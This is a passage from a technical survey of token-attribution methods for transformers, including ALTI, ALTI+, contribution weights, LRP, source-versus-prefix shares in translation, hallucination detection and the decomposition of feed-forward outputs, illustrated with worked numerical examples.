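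The advantage of distances may not extend to other architectures. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) applied both rules to Mamba, a language model architecture without attention, on a copying task where the correct source token is known. Euclidean norms beat the ALTI rule on all three measures in Mamba-2, but on only one in Mamba-1.

### Consistency across random seeds

Ferrando and colleagues also checked whether ALTI gives similar explanations for similar models. They used SST-2 to fine-tune ten BERT models that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. For each pair of models, they compared the top quarter of tokens using the Jaccard score, the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. If two lists of five tokens have four in common, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. ALTI's lists overlapped more than those of the gradient methods, and its full rankings were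 also more strongly correlated between models.

The test assumes that models with nearly the same predictions should get the same explanations. But two models could reach the same answer from different tokens, and a faithful method should then rank the tokens differently. Even a method that always ranked tokens from left to right would get a perfect score. Consistency is therefore useful mainly alongside the erasure results, where ALTI also did well.

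Other ways of scoring vectors have been less stable. Mickus and Vázquez also compared the relative lengths and cosines of the terms in their translation models with BLEU, a measure of translation quality. For changes in the bias term's cosine, the correlation's strength was 0.10 with one random seed and 0.41 with another. The scores also generally correlated less strongly with quality for individual sentences than for the whole test set, which is a problem for a method meant to explain a single prediction.

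### The disagreement over the second normalization

GlobEnc agreed much less with gradients without the second layer normalization. But when Ferrando and colleagues added it to ALTI, they found almost no difference in how fast the predicted probability fell as they removed tokens. This held on average over the ten BERT models, and they saw similar patterns with other models and datasets.

The two findings may both be right, because they concern different scoring rules. The paper on ALTI also reports results for norms with one normalization and for GlobEnc, which adds the second. Adding it raised BERT's comprehensiveness from 0.134 to 0.174 on SST-2 and from 0.148 to 0.207 on IMDB, but lowered it from 0.273 to 0.251 on the agreement task. The second normalization improved norm-based scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, though by less than one would expect from the correlations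 with gradients.

Outliers could explain the difference between the rules. Modarressi and colleagues suspected that a few extreme scales in the first normalization distort the norms, and that the second normalization partly reverses those scales. ALTI uses L1 distances, which do not square the affected entries, so the distortion should affect it less. Neither paper tested this explanation.

### Contribution weights in current language models

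In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone criticize all the earlier scores. Attention weights would measure contributions correctly only if all transformed value vectors had the same length and the same angle to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, both vary widely even among tokens with similar weights. Norms account for length but not angle. The average cosine between a transformed value vector and the output is only about 0.01, so many vectors partly cancel each other or are nearly at right angles to the output.

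They object that ALTI's distances cannot distinguish a vector that supports the output from one that opposes it, and do not divide the output into parts. The example of A, B and C supports both points. A raises the output's first entry and B lowers it, but both get a share of zero. The shares add up to 100 percent only because ALTI's last step normalizes them.

Their own measure, the contribution weight, is the projection rule applied to attention:

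$$c_{i,j} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{i,j}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

The vector $o_i$ can be the output of one head or the combined output of all heads, and the choice can change the sign of a token's share. Suppose one token produces all of one head's output, (1, 0), and another head outputs (−3, 0). The token's share of the first head's output is 100 percent. But the combined output is (−2, 0), and the token's share of that through the first head is −50 percent. Cunningham and Cirone use the combined output in their main tests.

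In removal tests on four current language models, contribution weights gave better rankings overall than attention weights or norms. Adding the angle improved the results more than any other step, including dividing the weighted norm by the length of the combined output. The tests used school mathematics problems and educational web pages, and averaged each token's score in a head over all later positions.

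In another test, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions requiring general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense with its lowest-ranked tokens removed. It kept its normal accuracy at higher removal rates when the tokens were ranked by contribution weight. This advantage was smaller when the ranking covered all layers together instead of each layer separately, so the weights seem less comparable between layers than within one.

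The experiments used the absolute value of the contribution weight, so a share of −100 percent counted as much as one of +100 percent. In the example, A, B and C then score 150, 100 and 50 percent, the same ratio as their norms, because all three vectors are at 45 degrees to the output or its opposite. The improvement over norms therefore shows that norms overstate the importance of vectors nearly at right angles to the output. It does not show whether supporting and opposing tokens matter in different ways.

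Cunningham and Cirone also did not include ALTI's distance rule in their comparison. In one common case, the two rules nearly agree. If a contribution vector is much shorter than the output, then

$$\|y\| - \|y - c_j\| \approx \frac{y \cdot c_j}{\|y\|}$$

With Euclidean distance, ALTI scores a vector that is short compared with the output almost exactly in proportion to its projection onto the output, except that opposing vectors get zero. For the output (10, 0) and the vector (0.5, 0.5), ALTI's score before normalization is 0.49 and the projection is 0.50. In a BERT attention block, tokens other than the one being updated add only a small part of the output, so most of their vectors are short. Ferrando and colleagues' finding that Euclidean distances beat norms is therefore indirect evidence for projections in BERT too. The two scores can differ more for attention outputs without the residual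 connection, because the vectors there can be long compared with their sum.

### What direction adds for attention sinks

Cunningham and Cirone measured how well the contribution weight's factors predict it in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of the weight's variation that each factor, or product of factors, explains.

| Factors | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8% | 45% |
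| Weight × relative norm | 16% | 58% |
| Weight × cosine | 61% | 83% |
| Relative norm × cosine | 73% | 2% |

Direction matters more than length for ordinary tokens. The first token usually acts as an attention sink, and its contribution depends very little on its attention weight. On average, it receives 71 percent of the attention weight, but its contribution is only 14 percent. These results describe the measure, which is by definition the product of the three factors. The evidence that the measure identifies important tokens comes from the removal tests.

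The direction of a sink's value vector also affects how the sink shortens a head's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the sink's value vector and those of other tokens is about −0.2, compared with about +0.2 among the other tokens. Let $\alpha$ be the sink's attention weight, $v$ its transformed value vector and $w$ the average output of the other tokens, weighted by their attention. The head's output is then $\alpha v + (1-\alpha) w$. If $v$ has length 0.3, $w$ has length 1 and their cosine is −0.2, the output reaches its minimum length of 0.27 when the sink has 88 percent of the weight. If the sink had all the weight, the length would be 0.30.

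A head can therefore minimize its output without putting all its weight on the sink. Cunningham and Cirone found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and attribute it to the vectors' opposing directions. Opposition strengthens the effect but is not necessary for it. If the vectors had the same lengths but were at right angles, the output would still be shortest with 92 percent of the weight on the sink.

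The main removal tests kept attention sinks in place. When sinks could be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights first took out the sinks, and the models failed almost immediately. Contribution weights ranked the sinks lower, so performance declined more gradually. But Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the scores ranked some of them among the least important tokens, so removing the lowest-ranked tokens damaged the model early. A model may therefore still need a token whose projection or norm is small.

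### When distance from the output makes a token more important

Research on saving memory uses distance in the opposite way from ALTI. Language models store the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, and evicting some of them can save space. *CAOTE* (2025) scores each token by how much its eviction would change the attention output. *DropKV* (2026) uses the exact shift in a head's output after the softmax redistributes the evicted token's weight.

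A token counts as more important here when its value vector is far from the output, whereas ALTI gives a token a higher score for being close. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) likewise treats a token as important only if it receives some attention and its value differs from the output.

ALTI measures the distance between the output and the token's value vector after multiplying that vector by the attention weight, while eviction scores use the value vector before that multiplication, because the remaining tokens take over the evicted token's weight. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and the same value vector, (2, 2). Each adds (1, 1) to the output of (2, 2), so norms, projections and ALTI all give each token 50 percent. Evicting either one leaves the output unchanged, because the other then gets all the weight.

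## Source sentence versus translated prefix in machine translation

A translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and the target prefix together. The source supplies the meaning, while the prefix shows what the model has already translated and what would be grammatical next. For a translation $y_1,\dots,y_T$ of a source sentence $x$, the model computes

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

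A word alignment divides credit only among source words, so it looks the same whether the source accounts for 90 percent of a prediction or 10 percent. The difference matters for hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. Researchers usually attribute them to too much influence from the prefix. The noise test by Ferrando and Costa-jussà measures sensitivity to the source and the prefix separately, instead of giving their shares of one total.

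### Relevance propagation with a fixed total

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured these shares with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method first developed for computer vision. LRP starts with the logit of the model's top-ranked next token and passes this amount, called relevance, backwards through the network. Each neuron divides all the relevance it receives among its inputs, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. At every cross-attention block, some relevance leaves the decoder for the encoder, which carries it back to the source tokens. The rest ends up on the prefix tokens. If the total is set to 1, then at every step $t$

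$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

Suppose input $i$ adds $z_i$ to a neuron with relevance $R$. Leaving out bias terms, the rule is

$$R_i = R\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_i^+}{\sum_k z_k^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_i^-}{\sum_k z_k^-}\right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

where $z^+$ keeps only positive values and $z^-$ only negative ones. Voita and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0, which gives relevance only to inputs that raise the neuron's value. For the softmax, layer normalization and residual connections, they first use a linear approximation to work out what each input adds.

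The choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can change the result considerably. If a source neuron adds 3 and two prefix neurons add 1 and −2, the source gets 75 percent of the relevance under the setting Voita and colleagues used, but only 37.5 percent if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half. They rejected the equal setting because the resulting heatmaps did not look reasonable. Since that was a judgment, their comparisons between positions and models are more informative than the exact percentages.

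### The source share along a sentence and during training

Voita and colleagues trained English–French models and averaged the shares over 1,000 sentence pairs that all had the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens. The source share is 100 percent for the first word because there is no prefix yet. It declines as the prefix grows and drops sharply when the model predicts the end of the sentence. Voita and colleagues suggest that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use but makes fluency harder to maintain.

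Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, generally relied more on the source and concentrated their relevance on fewer tokens. Within a single training run, the source share fell, then rose, then changed very little. After about 20,000 batches, the distribution of relevance was already close to its final state.

The source's end-of-sentence token received far more relevance than any other source token, although its norm-based score in German–English models is very low. This may be because LRP also passes relevance through the softmax that computes the attention weights, so a token can receive relevance for lowering the weights of other tokens.

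To study hallucination, Voita and colleagues gave the model different prefixes. The source share was higher when the prefixes came from the model's own translations than from reference translations, perhaps because the model's translations are simpler. When the prefix came from an unrelated sentence, the share dropped at every position, even with a one-token prefix.

In ordinary training, a model sees only correct prefixes, but in use it has to continue its own output, which may contain errors. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Voita and colleagues tested two ways to reduce it. Minimum risk training minimizes the expected error over a set of candidate translations, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it. Word dropout replaces 10 percent of the training tokens with random ones.

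Both methods raised the source share when applied to the target side. With unrelated prefixes, the model from minimum risk training had the highest source share, and word dropout on the source side lowered the share. Earlier work had found that minimum risk training reduces hallucinations, so these results fit the idea that relying too much on the prefix causes hallucinations. But Voita and colleagues measured relevance and did not count hallucinations.

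### ALTI+ step by step

Voita and colleagues reported averages over whole datasets. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando and colleagues proposed ALTI+, which divides a single prediction among the source and prefix tokens. It extends ALTI, which scores a vector by its distance from the output, to models with an encoder and a decoder:

1. **Encoder.** Multiply ALTI's layer matrices to get $C^{\text{enc}}$. Row $j$ gives each source token's share of the encoder output $e_j$.
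2. **Decoder self-attention.** Split the block's output $s_t$ into one part per prefix token. The latest token's part includes the residual vector. ALTI's distance rule turns the parts into shares.
3. **Cross-attention.** The output of this block is $\mathrm{LN}\big(\sum_j F_t(e_j) + b + s_t\big)$, where $F_t(e_j)$ is what the heads read from $e_j$ and $b$ is a bias. Apply the distance rule again, with one part for each encoder output and one for $s_t$. The prefix can enter this block's output only through $s_t$, which arrives by the residual connection, so the share of $s_t$ is the prefix's share.
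4. **One decoder layer.** Multiply the shares of the encoder outputs by $C^{\text{enc}}$ to get the source matrix $S^\ell$. Multiply the self-attention shares by the share of $s_t$ to get the prefix matrix $P^\ell$.
5. **All decoder layers.** Combine the layers, starting from $R^1_{\text{source}} = S^1$:

$$R^\ell_{\text{source}} = P^\ell R^{\ell-1}_{\text{source}} + S^\ell, \qquad R_{\text{prefix}} = P^L P^{L-1}\cdots P^1$$

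Suppose a model with one decoder layer is translating "Das Haus". It has written "The" and is about to predict "house". The first encoder output comes 80 percent from "Das" and 20 percent from "Haus", and the second comes 30 percent from "Das" and 70 percent from "Haus". In the decoder, the self-attention block's output comes 25 percent from the start token and 75 percent from "The". That vector enters the cross-attention block through the residual connection and contributes 40 percent of the block's output. The first encoder output contributes 10 percent and the second contributes 50 percent.

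| Input token | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Das | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Haus | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Start token | 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.10 |
| The | 0.4 × 0.75 | 0.30 |

The source share is 0.60 and the prefix share is 0.40. ALTI+ counts the start token as part of the prefix, so the source share can be below 1 even for the first translated word.

With more layers, the vectors at earlier target positions already contain information from the source, which ALTI+ counts as source contribution. If the residual vector's share is $r$ at every position in each of $L$ layers, the final prefix share is $r^L$. With two layers and $r = 0.4$, the prefix share would be 16 percent. For a six-layer decoder to end with a prefix share of 35 percent, $r$ has to be about 0.84, so each layer draws only 16 percent from the source.

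Like ALTI, ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward networks and gives the same shares for every possible next word. LRP can give different shares for different next words because it starts from the logit of a particular one.

### What ALTI+ found in translation models

Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI+ to their six-layer German–English model and to M2M, a 418-million-parameter model that covers 100 languages. At the encoder output, the source token at the same position accounted for 41 percent of the vector in the German–English model and more than 47 percent in M2M, even though M2M has 12 encoder layers. Brunner and colleagues had estimated about 10 percent for an encoder-only model, using a different method. Since more than half of each encoder output comes from other tokens, cross-attention to the position of "Haus" doesn't measure the contribution of the word "Haus" alone.

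The decomposition also made it possible to test directly why models attend to the end-of-sentence token. In almost every decoder layer, the attention weight on this token correlated strongly with the residual vector's relative contribution, particularly in the last layers. This supports the view that attending to the token lets information from the translated prefix pass through the layer, although the token's very short value vector would produce some correlation anyway.

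Ferrando and colleagues inserted an unknown-word token into the prefix to provoke hallucinations. They counted a case as a hallucination if the BLEU score was at least 20 without the token and at most 3 with it. The source share fell sharply in these cases, as it had when Voita and colleagues used unrelated prefixes.

In M2M, the source share was also much lower for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than in the opposite direction. Each of these languages has fewer than 1 million sentence pairs of translation data, compared with more than 100 million for French and Spanish, where the shares were similar to each other. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a prefix in a rarely seen language like a corrupted one, but they did not test this. The result agrees with Voita and colleagues' finding that models trained on less data rely less on the source.

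### Low source share as a hallucination detector

Provoked hallucinations may differ from naturally occurring ones. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested ALTI+ on the natural kind. They averaged the source share over each translation's words and flagged translations with low averages. The test set held 3,415 German–English translations, which other researchers had selected from 1.8 million as likely to be faulty. Annotators had labeled 323 as hallucinations, including some "fully detached" ones with no support in the source.

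The table gives two measures in percent. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one, so guessing scores 50. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector flags enough to catch 90 percent of all hallucinations.

| Detector | AUC, all | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
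|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| Model's log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| COMET-QE, a quality estimator | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |
| LaBSE, sentence similarity | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

For fully detached hallucinations, the source share was more than twice as precise as the model's own log-probability and nearly matched LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meanings of the source and the translation. For hallucinations in general, it was not much use at this level of recall. Its precision was 12.5 percent, while flagging every translation would give 9.5 percent, the proportion of hallucinations in the set. Dale and colleagues suggest that this is because the source share is averaged over the whole sentence, so a few invented words barely change it when the sentence is long.

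The source share can also help choose a better translation. Dale and colleagues generated ten alternative translations for each of 200 source sentences and kept the one with the highest share. According to human annotators, this cut the hallucination rate by a factor of 2.5 to 3, about as much as choosing with COMET-QE and slightly less than choosing with LaBSE.

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) likewise built a hallucination detector from relative token contributions. On English–Chinese and German–English translation, it outperformed classifiers based on quality estimation or large pretrained models.

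Results over more languages were less favorable. For *HalOmi* (2023), Dale, Voita and colleagues had professional translators annotate NLLB output in 18 translation directions, with 144 to 197 sentence pairs in each. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of severity and 0.5 is chance, log-probability averaged 0.79 and the source share 0.74. The source share scored higher than log-probability, 0.83 to 0.72, on hallucinations that the researchers had provoked by multiplying the output of every cross-attention block by 0.3. This is probably because the intervention directly reduces what the source share measures. Evidence from provoked hallucinations can therefore make ALTI+ look better than it is.

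*HalOmi* also tested methods for detecting individual invented words, and the source share did better than log-probability. For omissions, where the translation leaves something out, the best sentence-level detector measured how much the model used each source token. It scored 0.77, compared with 0.56 for log-probability.

A detector based on unusual attention patterns scored only 0.53 for hallucinations. In most heads, about 75 percent of the attention went to the end-of-sentence token, but ignoring this token did not improve the result. The same detector scored 0.70 for omissions, so attention weights were of some use for detecting them.

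### Source contribution in direct speech translation

A direct speech translation model turns speech in one language into text in another without producing a transcript first. Developers usually pretrain its encoder on speech recognition. *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation* (Alastruey, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2024) used ALTI+ to study the effect of this pretraining. It tracked the source share during the training of English–German speech models with and without pretraining, and of a text translation model.

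The text model and the pretrained speech model both settled at a source share of about 65 percent after roughly 6,000 updates. The speech model without pretraining took about 30,000 updates to settle, at a lower share. The pretrained model also skipped the early fall in the source share that Voita and colleagues had described. Alastruey and colleagues conclude that this fall occurs because an untrained encoder provides no useful information, so the decoder relies on the prefix, and not because the model needs to learn the target language first.

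They tested the idea by changing the sum after each cross-attention block:

$$x_{\text{out}} = 0.65\,\mathrm{LN}(x_{\text{attn}}) + 0.35\,\mathrm{LN}(x_{\text{res}})$$

Here $x_{\text{attn}}$ is the cross-attention output and $x_{\text{res}}$ is the residual vector. The normalization gives both vectors the same length, so the model cannot undo the weighting by producing a short attention output. The table shows BLEU scores for translation from English.

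| Model | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | 22.4 | 27.3 | 32.3 |
| No pretraining | 20.4 | 26.3 | 30.9 |
| No pretraining, weighted sum | 22.2 | 27.2 | 32.4 |

The change recovered nearly all the benefit of pretraining, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between source share and quality would be. But it does not show that 65 percent is the best share, because that figure described the whole decoder, while the new weights act in every layer. If the weights translated directly into shares, the prefix's share after two layers would be only 0.35², or about 12 percent. Equal weights with normalization also helped, giving 21.6 for German.

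### Translation by large language models

A decoder-only language model processes the source sentence, the translated prefix and any example translations as one sequence, with no cross-attention block. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) applied ALTI to Llama-2 7B and to Tower 7B, a version of Llama-2 further trained on multilingual text, including translations. For each of four translation directions, they analyzed more than 1,000 prompts, each containing five example translations.

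In Tower, the source sentence contributed more than any other part of the prompt throughout the translation. The prefix's share grew as the translation got longer, and the source's share declined near the end, as in encoder-decoder models. Earlier examples contributed more than later ones. In models not trained on translated text, the first example ranked highest in over 95 percent of German-to-English cases, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

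Rollout tends to give early tokens higher scores, so the method may produce part of this pattern. This bias cannot explain all of the pattern, because a task description placed before the examples scored much lower than the examples did. The advantage of the early examples also shrank considerably when Zaranis and colleagues made the last example a copy of the test sentence with its translation.

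They then tested whether a low source share could detect hallucinations. The AUC was 97.3 for Tower from German to English, 88.7 for Tower from English to Russian, and 52.3 for Llama-2 from English to Russian. These scores are based on only 11, 10 and 23 hallucinations, respectively. Tower's hallucinations were mostly copies of an example translation, so they drew little on the source sentence, whereas Llama-2's usually were not copies.

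Whether a language model hallucinates also depends on the language it is writing in. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations in Chinese, of which only 5 to 19 did so in each of the other target languages. An explanation based only on the source sentence would not account for this difference.

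Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that translation depends on by replacing the outputs of individual heads in Llama-2 7B while it translated single words. Fewer than 5 percent of heads had a substantial effect. Using attention weights multiplied by value vectors, they divided these heads into those that read the source word, those that read cues such as the language name, and those that read neighboring tokens.

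Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, extended this approach to whole sentences with Gemma-3, Qwen3 and Llama models in 20 translation directions. They changed the examples in the prompt to use the wrong languages or pair unrelated sentences, then restored one head at a time. The heads that carried the target language were mostly different from those that carried the requirement to preserve meaning. Adding the average outputs of about 1 percent of heads from each group made Gemma-3 12B translate without instructions about as well as with them. These experiments show where the model represents the task, but they don't measure how much of each translated word comes from the source.

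Detectors based on contributions are also used outside translation. *TPA* (2025) divides the probability of each next token among sources that include the question, retrieved documents and the model's earlier output. It splits each head's contribution by attention weight alone, so it ignores differences between value vectors.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a test on 120 factual questions in which a language model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the attribution and the question received 25 percent. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the common mistake of concluding from such shares that the question hardly mattered.

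Nguyen's example is the translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When both the prompt and the translated prefix can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to the prefix, "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. When the prefix stays in the input but only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black", because that word determines the adjective's meaning.

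## Dividing the output of feed-forward networks among tokens

GlobEnc and ALTI leave the output of the feed-forward networks out of their token scores, but two methods from 2023 include it. DecompX multiplies each token's part by a slope, and *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses integrated gradients. The two rules give the same split for the networks in BERT and GPT-2. Other rules give different splits that also add up to the output, and the gated networks in current language models require a further choice.

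### How a feed-forward network changes the mix

After the attention block, the vector at each position mixes contributions from several tokens, and the feed-forward network can strengthen some and weaken others.

Suppose the vector at a position is the sum of (3, 0) from token A and (0, 1) from token B. One neuron, a unit between the feed-forward network's two linear maps, depends only on the second entry, and the network multiplies that neuron's value by 5. The network's output is therefore (0, 5), which comes entirely from B. After the residual connection adds the original vector, A's part is still (3, 0), but B's is now (0, 6). B's share of the summed norms has risen from 25 to 67 percent, although the network received no new information from other positions.

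In models such as BERT and GPT-2, the feed-forward networks hold about two-thirds of each layer's parameters, so they have plenty of capacity to change how much each token contributes. In an example from Kobayashi and colleagues, BERT receives the input "Tokyo is the capital of [MASK]", and the feed-forward network in its last layer increases the contribution of "Tokyo" to the vector at the masked position.

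### Why the split is not unique

In the example, only B's part reaches the neuron, so there is nothing to divide. Usually a neuron's input is a sum of parts from many tokens, $s = \sum_k c_k$, and the network applies a non-linear activation function $g$ to the sum. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a ReLU neuron. The input is then 1, so the output is also 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3 instead of 1. We could instead add the tokens one at a time and credit each with the change in output. If the 3 comes first, the output rises to 3 and then falls to 1, so the tokens are credited with 3 and −2. If the −2 comes first, the output stays at 0 and then rises to 1, so the credits are 1 and 0. Both splits add up to the correct output,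 as do infinitely many others, so a method needs another criterion to choose one.

### Two rules that give the same answer

In DecompX, Modarressi and colleagues replace the activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point that the neuron has actually reached. The slope of this line is the neuron's output divided by its input, and every token's part is multiplied by it:

$$g(s) = \sum_k \frac{g(s)}{s}\,c_k$$

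If the parts are 3 and −2, the slope is 1/1 = 1, so the tokens get 3 and −2. Modarressi and colleagues considered giving each token its own slope but thought this would need more justification.

Kobayashi and colleagues instead use integrated gradients, starting from a baseline where every part is zero. They scale all the parts up together from zero to their real values and add up the gradient along the way. For token $k$, this gives

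$$\mathrm{IG}_k = c_k \int_0^1 g'(ts)\,dt = c_k\,\frac{g(s) - g(0)}{s}$$

The integral has this simple form because the activation function depends only on the sum, so the path from zero is a single line. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is also zero at zero. With $g(0) = 0$, the integral equals $c_k\,g(s)/s$, which is the slope rule. If $s$ is zero, the slope is 0/0, but for a smooth function the integral equals $c_k\,g'(0)$.

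Kobayashi and colleagues describe the DecompX rule as a coarse linear approximation and their own as free of approximation, and they leave the effect of this difference to future work. The derivation shows that the two rules give the same result at this step, so a single division can replace the integral they computed numerically. They warn that their method would require a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. The division avoids the computation needed for integration, but the method must still keep a separate vector for every pair of tokens.

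For the smooth activation functions in common use, the slope is the fraction of the input that passes through. GELU is $s\,\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi(s)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $s$, so its slope is $\Phi(s)$. SiLU, also called Swish, is $s$ times the sigmoid of $s$, so its slope is the sigmoid. Both slopes lie between 0 and 1. Modarressi and colleagues assumed that the activation function never decreases. GELU does decrease for some negative inputs, but its slope $\Phi(s)$ is still positive there.

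### Who gets the bias

The two papers differ in how they treat biases, the learned constants that come from no token. Kobayashi and colleagues count the bias as one more part of the neuron's input and leave its share of the output out of the token scores. Modarressi and colleagues offer two options. One drops the biases, so the parts no longer add up to the model's real output. The other divides each bias vector $b$ among the tokens in proportion to $|b \cdot c_k|$, the size of its dot product with each token's part $c_k$.

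Suppose a neuron receives 3 and −2 from two tokens and a bias of 1, so its input and output are both 2. Kobayashi and colleagues would attribute 3 and −2 to the tokens and 1 to the bias. If the vector contained only this neuron, DecompX would divide the bias between the tokens in the ratio 3 to 2, giving them 3.6 and −1.6. Because the weights use absolute values, even a token whose contribution has the opposite sign to the bias receives part of it.

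### Shapley values and neurons that are switched off

Shapley values, used in game theory to divide a payoff among players, also add up to the output. They average a token's effect over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. For the parts 3 and −2, the effects were 3 and −2 in one order and 1 and 0 in the other, so the Shapley values are 2 and −1.

The rules differ more when the neuron is off. If the parts are 2 and −3, their sum is −1 and ReLU outputs 0. The slope is also 0, so both tokens get 0. Under Shapley values, they get 1 and −1.

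For example, this neuron might respond to praise, with "good" supplying the 2 and "not" the −3. Without "not", the neuron would output 2, so "not" has a large effect on it. The slope rule gives "not" no credit because it divides only the neuron's actual output, not the output that the token prevented. The token may still get credit through other neurons.

A third published rule comes from *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023). It multiplies each part by the slope of the tangent at $s$, leaving a constant that belongs to no token. For ReLU this agrees with the slope rule, but for GELU it does not:

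| Rule | ReLU, parts 3 and −2 | ReLU, parts 2 and −3 | GELU, parts 3 and −2 | GELU, parts 2 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope rule, integrated gradients | 3 and −2 | 0 and 0 | 2.52 and −1.68 | 0.32 and −0.48 |
| Tangent slope | 3 and −2 | 0 and 0 | 3.25 and −2.17 | −0.17 and 0.25 |
| Shapley values | 2 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1.94 and −1.10 | 0.90 and −1.06 |

In both GELU columns, the tangent rule also leaves a constant of −0.24. It reverses the signs in the last column because GELU is decreasing at −1. The slope rule now gives the suppressing token some credit, but less than half its Shapley value.

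One drawback of Shapley values is that a word's total can depend on how the tokenizer splits it. If the −3 comes from a word split into two pieces of −1.5 each, the pieces together get −0.83 instead of −1. The slope rule gives the same total however a word is split. Shapley values are also slow to compute, since the number of combinations doubles with each extra token. In BERT-tiny, which has only two layers, Kobayashi and colleagues needed more than 15 minutes for an input of 15 tokens, even with methods that sample the combinations, while integrated gradients took less than a second.

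They also compared the two methods on ten short inputs and found that both gave similar estimates of how much each component changes the token contributions. This supports their overall averages, but it does not show that the methods rank individual tokens alike or agree in larger models. The choice of rule can matter a lot in tests on language models. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *DePass* that dividing each neuron's output among tokens with a softmax gave much better erasure scores than a linear split.

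### How much feed-forward networks change token contributions

Kobayashi and colleagues used their rule to measure the effect of each component after the attention block. They studied 11 masked language models (nine versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa) and two small decoders, GPT-2 and OPT, on text from Wikipedia and film reviews.

For each input, they made a table of the contribution of every token to every position, scored by Euclidean norm. They made one such table before the feed-forward network and another after it, and computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two. The change is $1 - \rho$, so it is 0 if the component leaves the ranking as it was. They did the same for the residual connection and the layer normalization. The averages over layers on Wikipedia were:

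| Component | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Layer normalization | 0.27 | 0.38 |

On average, layer normalization thus changed the rankings more than the feed-forward network did, but the effects varied widely between layers. The feed-forward networks had the most effect in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 of BERT-base, and in the early layers of GPT-2. In the other models, the changes were similarly larger in the middle and late layers of the masked models and in the early layers of the decoders.

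Kobayashi and colleagues subtracted the table before each network from the table after it and averaged the differences for each pair of tokens to see which connections the networks strengthen. Many of the pairs with the largest increases belong together as a word or phrase, such as the two halves of "transcend", "soap opera" and "Latin America" in BERT's first two layers, and the pieces of "studies" and the phrase "rather than" in GPT-2. In layer 11 of BERT, most of the top ten pairs are two occurrences of the same word, such as "highway".

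One of the researchers sorted the top 50 pairs in each layer into categories by hand. The mix of categories differed from that of random pairs, including random pairs of neighboring tokens. But these categories describe only the most extreme pairs, and a second annotator might have sorted some differently. The increase had a rank correlation of only 0.06 to 0.14 with a measure of co-occurrence, so the networks also do more than strengthen links between words that often occur together.

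### Cancellation by the surrounding components

Much of the change does not last until the end of the block. When Kobayashi and colleagues compared the contributions before the feed-forward network with those after each later step, the difference was large at first and then shrank. (For GPT-2, they included the first normalization of the next layer, so that both models ended with a normalization.)

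One cause is the residual connection. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the network is more than twice as long as the network's output, so the sum stays close to the earlier mixture. This effect is weaker in layers 10 and 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2, where the networks also change the contributions most.

The other cause is layer normalization. A few entries of the network's output are much larger than the rest, and the learned scale $\gamma$ tends to be small for those entries. In the layers where the network has a relatively large effect, the correlation between $\gamma$ and the average size of each entry ranged from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT-base and from −0.22 to −0.59 in GPT-2.

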